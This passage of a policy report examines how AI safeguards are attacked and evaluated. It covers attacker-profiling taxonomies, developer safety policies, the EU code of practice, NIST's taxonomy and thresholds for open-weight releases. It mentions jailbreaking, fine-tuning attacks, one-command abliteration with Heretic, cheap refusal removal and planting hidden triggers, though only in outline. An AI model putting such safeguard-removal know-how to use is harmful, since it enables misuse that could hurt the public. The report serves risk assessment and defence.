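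The choice of grader can also change the result. Hossain and colleagues scored the same attacked models with two versions of StrongREJECT. With one version, the average harm from malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without CRL, while with the other, CRL lowered it from 0.76 to 0.70. Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders can be fooled, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

Independent testers make mistakes too. If they build their own version of a defence and it fails, they may have built it badly. Qi and colleagues avoided much of this risk by attacking the models the developers had released and asking the developers to check their work.

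Suppose a report on the sourdough model says that two outside engineers had the weights, a full description of the defence and $5,000 to spend. After two weeks, their best copy answered 90% of requests for recipes and kept 97% of the original's score on general tests. The developer can compare those engineers with the people likely to download the model, and decide whether the release is acceptable even if the refusals don't work. If the report says only that the model "resisted 98% of attacks", the developer can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attackers were weak, and should assume the attackers were weak.

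## How do developers and rule-makers specify the attacker?

Before testing a safeguard, a developer has to decide which attackers it should stop. Many large developers publish safety policies that explain what they will do as their models become more dangerous, but most of these policies describe attackers in a few words, if at all. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise safeguards that withstand attack, but the code doesn't specify how strong an attack. There is also disagreement about whether an open-weight model should meet a stricter safety threshold than an API-served one.

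### What company policies say about attackers

James Zhang, a master's student at Tsinghua University, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Zhang collected every description of an attacker who wanted help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as the policies stood on 21 April 2026. These are some of the descriptions, shortened:

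| Developer | Attacker who wants a weapon | Attacker who wants to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Someone moderately skilled, such as a person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | None described |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
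| Microsoft | People with a science or engineering education; experts with PhDs | Anyone from a low-skilled person to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background, experts, terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None described | None described |

Five of the twelve policies describe no hacker. Anthropic's is one of them, although the company has published detailed accounts of people who used Claude for hacking. The comparison also leaves out fraud and surveillance, which were common in those accounts.

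Magic's description of a hacker is the easiest to turn into a test because it specifies the attacker's skill, time and money. A phrase like "low-skilled actor" leaves testers to guess, for example, how many attempts to allow. A model that fails a hacking task five times may still succeed within a hundred attempts.

A few companies tie the attacker they assume to how they release a model. Meta aims to model adversaries whose abilities reflect "the specific deployment context", and OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access it expects attackers to have. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that an earlier Meta policy also made safeguards depend partly on release plans, but prescribed no fixed set of safeguards.

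Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons have low to medium resources, so they probably could not steal a model as a crime syndicate or an insider might. This makes sense for a closed model, but the same people can download public weights.

Zhang notes that most of the detailed policies come from developers of closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they have in mind, even though they can't correct a mistake after release.

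### Six attributes of an attacker

To replace phrases like "well-resourced", Zhang proposes rating every attacker on six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at using and changing AI models | Writes prompts in an existing application | Does things with models that experts thought impossible |
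| Domain knowledge | What the attacker already knows about, for example, biology or hacking | Nothing relevant | Mastery of the field |
| Organisation | Size and structure of the group | One to four people who share all the work | A hundred or more people, with knowledge that outlasts any member |
| Infrastructure | Equipment and computers the attacker already has | Things anyone can buy or download | Large specialised facilities |
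| Money | What the attacker can spend | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | How long the attacker will pursue the goal, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months |

The money tiers are based partly on what past attacks cost. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, while the cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million (in 2026 dollars) on its sarin programme. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are few examples of such expensive attacks.

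The time tiers have a weaker basis. For physical attacks, Zhang used data on how long terrorists spent planning. For hacking, Zhang used data on how long intruders stayed in a network before someone noticed them, which leaves out their preparation. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both as rough guides.

The money tiers are useful for comparing the attacks in earlier sections. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, which is the second-highest tier. The tester who removed Kimi K2.5's refusals spent less than $500, which is in the lowest tier.

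The technical tiers already need an update. Zhang puts abliteration in the second-highest tier, along with fine-tuning and training a model from scratch, but Heretic abliterates a model with a single command, so someone with much less skill can now do it.

### One complete profile

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, the third of the five tiers for domain knowledge. The researcher works alone, has under $1,000, can use a shared university laboratory, and will pursue the goal for one to six months.

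Zhang rates this researcher's technical sophistication in the second tier, for people who run models on their own computers. But according to the description, the researcher has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier better. Testers who use the scale should therefore explain their ratings as well as list them.

The attacker's profile affects how a developer should test a model. A quiz on biology facts would reveal little about the danger, because the researcher already knows many of them. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with expertise instead of second-year undergraduates. Zhang's other example is a group of five criminals who know AI tools fairly well but not their targets. For that group, it would be more useful to test how well the model fills gaps in knowledge. A policy that called both attackers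 "moderately capable" would hide this difference.

### The same attacker with different access

The six attributes describe who is attacking, but not what a release lets that person do. A full threat model needs both.

If the model is available only through an API, the researcher has to write prompts that get past its refusals and filters. Several months is enough time to try thousands, but the provider may notice and ban the account. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, the researcher could probably afford a small training job, but would have to get the training data past screening and the model's answers past the output filter.

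With open weights, the researcher's lack of technical skill hardly matters, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. A small model might run on a laboratory computer. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs far more hardware than $1,000 can buy, so the researcher could use one only if a company sold cheap access to an altered copy.

Specifying only the attacker's access is just as incomplete. "An attacker with the weights" could mean this researcher or a government with a budget of $10 million, and a model might be safe to release if the researcher were the only one who wanted to misuse it.

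Zhang wants developers to publish attacker profiles in their safety policies and to explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. An outside body would check this and keep a public registry, with sensitive details removed. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial, which makes it harder to change what the trial is testing after seeing the results. If developers had to register an attacker before testing, they couldn't switch to a weaker one after a bad result. The registry should also record the attacker's access, which isn't one of the six attributes.

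### One release reaches every attacker

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* together. They assess a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where and under what oversight people will use the model.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including attackers, mistakes and faults in the model.
- Enabling capability: which abilities of the model would make the harm possible.
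- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies screen orders for dangerous DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The framework has no formula for this and relies on developers' overall judgement, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Resilience is especially hard to judge because it differs between countries, and a downloadable model is available in all of them.

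Concordia AI and Z.ai divide threat sources into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain or edit a model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have computing power, money and data comparable to a model developer's.

An API provider can try to exclude some of these people, but anyone who publishes weights gives them to all four groups. The groups also help each other; for example, skilled people upload uncensored models for ordinary users.

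The framework makes an exception for the largest models. Running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk. This is a good reason to expect fewer attackers at first, but hardware gets cheaper and the weights remain available.

### The call for lower thresholds

Concordia AI and Z.ai conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They give two main reasons. Attackers can use fine-tuning to get more capability out of an open-weight model than it shows at release, and nobody can monitor or ban its users.

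A developer who follows this advice has to avoid counting fine-tuning twice. Suppose a closed model becomes too dangerous at a score of 80 on some test. An open-weight model scores 65 at release and 75 after the developer fine-tunes it as an attacker would. The developer could compare 75 with 80, or lower the threshold by 10 points and compare 65 with 70. The model passes either way. Comparing 75 with 70 would count the same 10 points twice and wrongly fail the model. The lack of monitoring is a separate reason to set the threshold below 80.

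The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a model in the green zone and should suspend the release of one in the red zone. In the yellow zone, they can offer access in stages or only to approved users. Concordia AI and Z.ai give the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but its protection ends when the weights are public.

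### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

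Measure 5.1 deals most directly with attacks on safeguards. Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" and must take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy". The measure lists examples of safeguards, including data filtering, refusal training, output filters and staged access, but doesn't require any particular one.

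The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the appendices on testing.

| Provision | What signatories commit to | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.1 | Allow a safety margin in case people get around or disable the safeguards | The size of the margin |
| Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards robust enough for the planned release | How strong an attack they must withstand |
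| Measure 6.1 | Name the attackers who might steal the model | Which attackers to add to the outside criminals and insiders it already lists |
| Appendix 3.2 | Test the model with at least as much skill as the relevant misusers have at drawing out its abilities | Who those misusers are |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test safeguards under attack, in more depth when the release decision depends on them | Which attacks to use |

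The code describes thieves much more precisely than people who misuse a model. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to those of ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one target. These attackers have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. This definition covers most of Zhang's attributes. The glossary has no similar definition for someone who wants to jailbreak or retrain a model.

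Measure 5.1 could be demanding for a developer that plans to publish weights. If the model would be too dangerous without refusals, filters and bans, the developer would apparently have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of it or withhold the weights. But a company could dispute what "sufficiently robust" means, and a model that isn't dangerous without refusals doesn't need durable ones.

The code's commitment to protect a model from theft ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one people can already download.

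### What NIST's taxonomy offers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a vocabulary for describing attacks. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because this depends on what a system is for.

For predictive AI, such as image classifiers, they list six capabilities. An attacker may be able to control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs it receives or its source code, or to send it queries. The sixth, "label limit", is whether the attacker can choose the labels on training examples.

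Query access means much the same here as for a language model, but parameter control corresponds less closely to weight access. Vassilev and colleagues' examples of parameter control are planting a hidden trigger in a model and sending harmful updates to one that several parties train together. Those attackers want to harm someone else's system, while a person who removes refusals usually wants to use or share the altered model. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists misuse as a separate goal for generative AI and defines it as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has set.

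The taxonomy also sorts attackers by how much they know about the system, from white-box (everything) to black-box (little or nothing). Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. The list of six capabilities doesn't cover money, time or group size, so a developer could combine it with Zhang's attributes.

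### Should open releases meet a stricter threshold?

The argument for a stricter threshold for open-weight models is that the same capability helps more attackers when no safeguards block them. The main replies are that similar models are already available and that open weights bring benefits that closed models can't provide. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept parts of both replies.

In an invented example, 1,000 people want to use a model for serious harm. The table shows how many would get help they couldn't already get elsewhere. Except in the third row, the API's safeguards stop 95% of them.

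| Situation | API-served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No similar model is available | 50 | 1,000 |
| 900 of them can already use a similar model | 5 | 100 |
| No similar model is available, but the API's safeguards stop only 20% | 800 | 1,000 |
| No similar model is available, but only 100 of them can run the open-weight one | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, the open-weight model helps 20 times as many attackers as the API does. In the second, it adds much less harm, but still 20 times as much as the API. The availability of similar models is therefore a reason to relax the threshold for both kinds of release, but not necessarily to make the thresholds equal. Equal thresholds would follow only if nearly everyone who wanted to misuse the new model already had one as good.

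The third row is a better argument for nearly equal thresholds. If an API's safeguards barely work, keeping the weights private achieves little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly notes that fine-tuning services can override the safeguards of hosted models. The fourth row also supports similar thresholds, but only until someone sells access to an altered copy.

Open weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims and study a model's internals, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk. That could justify a release, but the developer should then say that it is accepting more risk in return, instead of treating the risk as equal.

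Many of the benefits also don't require dangerous abilities. A model doesn't need to know about biological weapons to translate a rare language, so filtering that knowledge out of its training data could reduce the risk and keep most of the value. Hacking skills are harder to filter out without losing value, because defenders use them too. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in the short term.

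*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several companies set risk thresholds relative to what competitors have released, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The EU's code also allows comparisons with other models, but with more safeguards. A signatory can skip some tests if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model", apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code. A model that skipped part of the assessment probably couldn't become the next reference, which makes it harder for small increases in risk to add up.

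A stricter threshold seems justified when API safeguards would stop most attackers and the new model is clearly better than anything they can download. Concordia AI and Z.ai similarly recommend reserving the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and using simpler checks for models well behind them.
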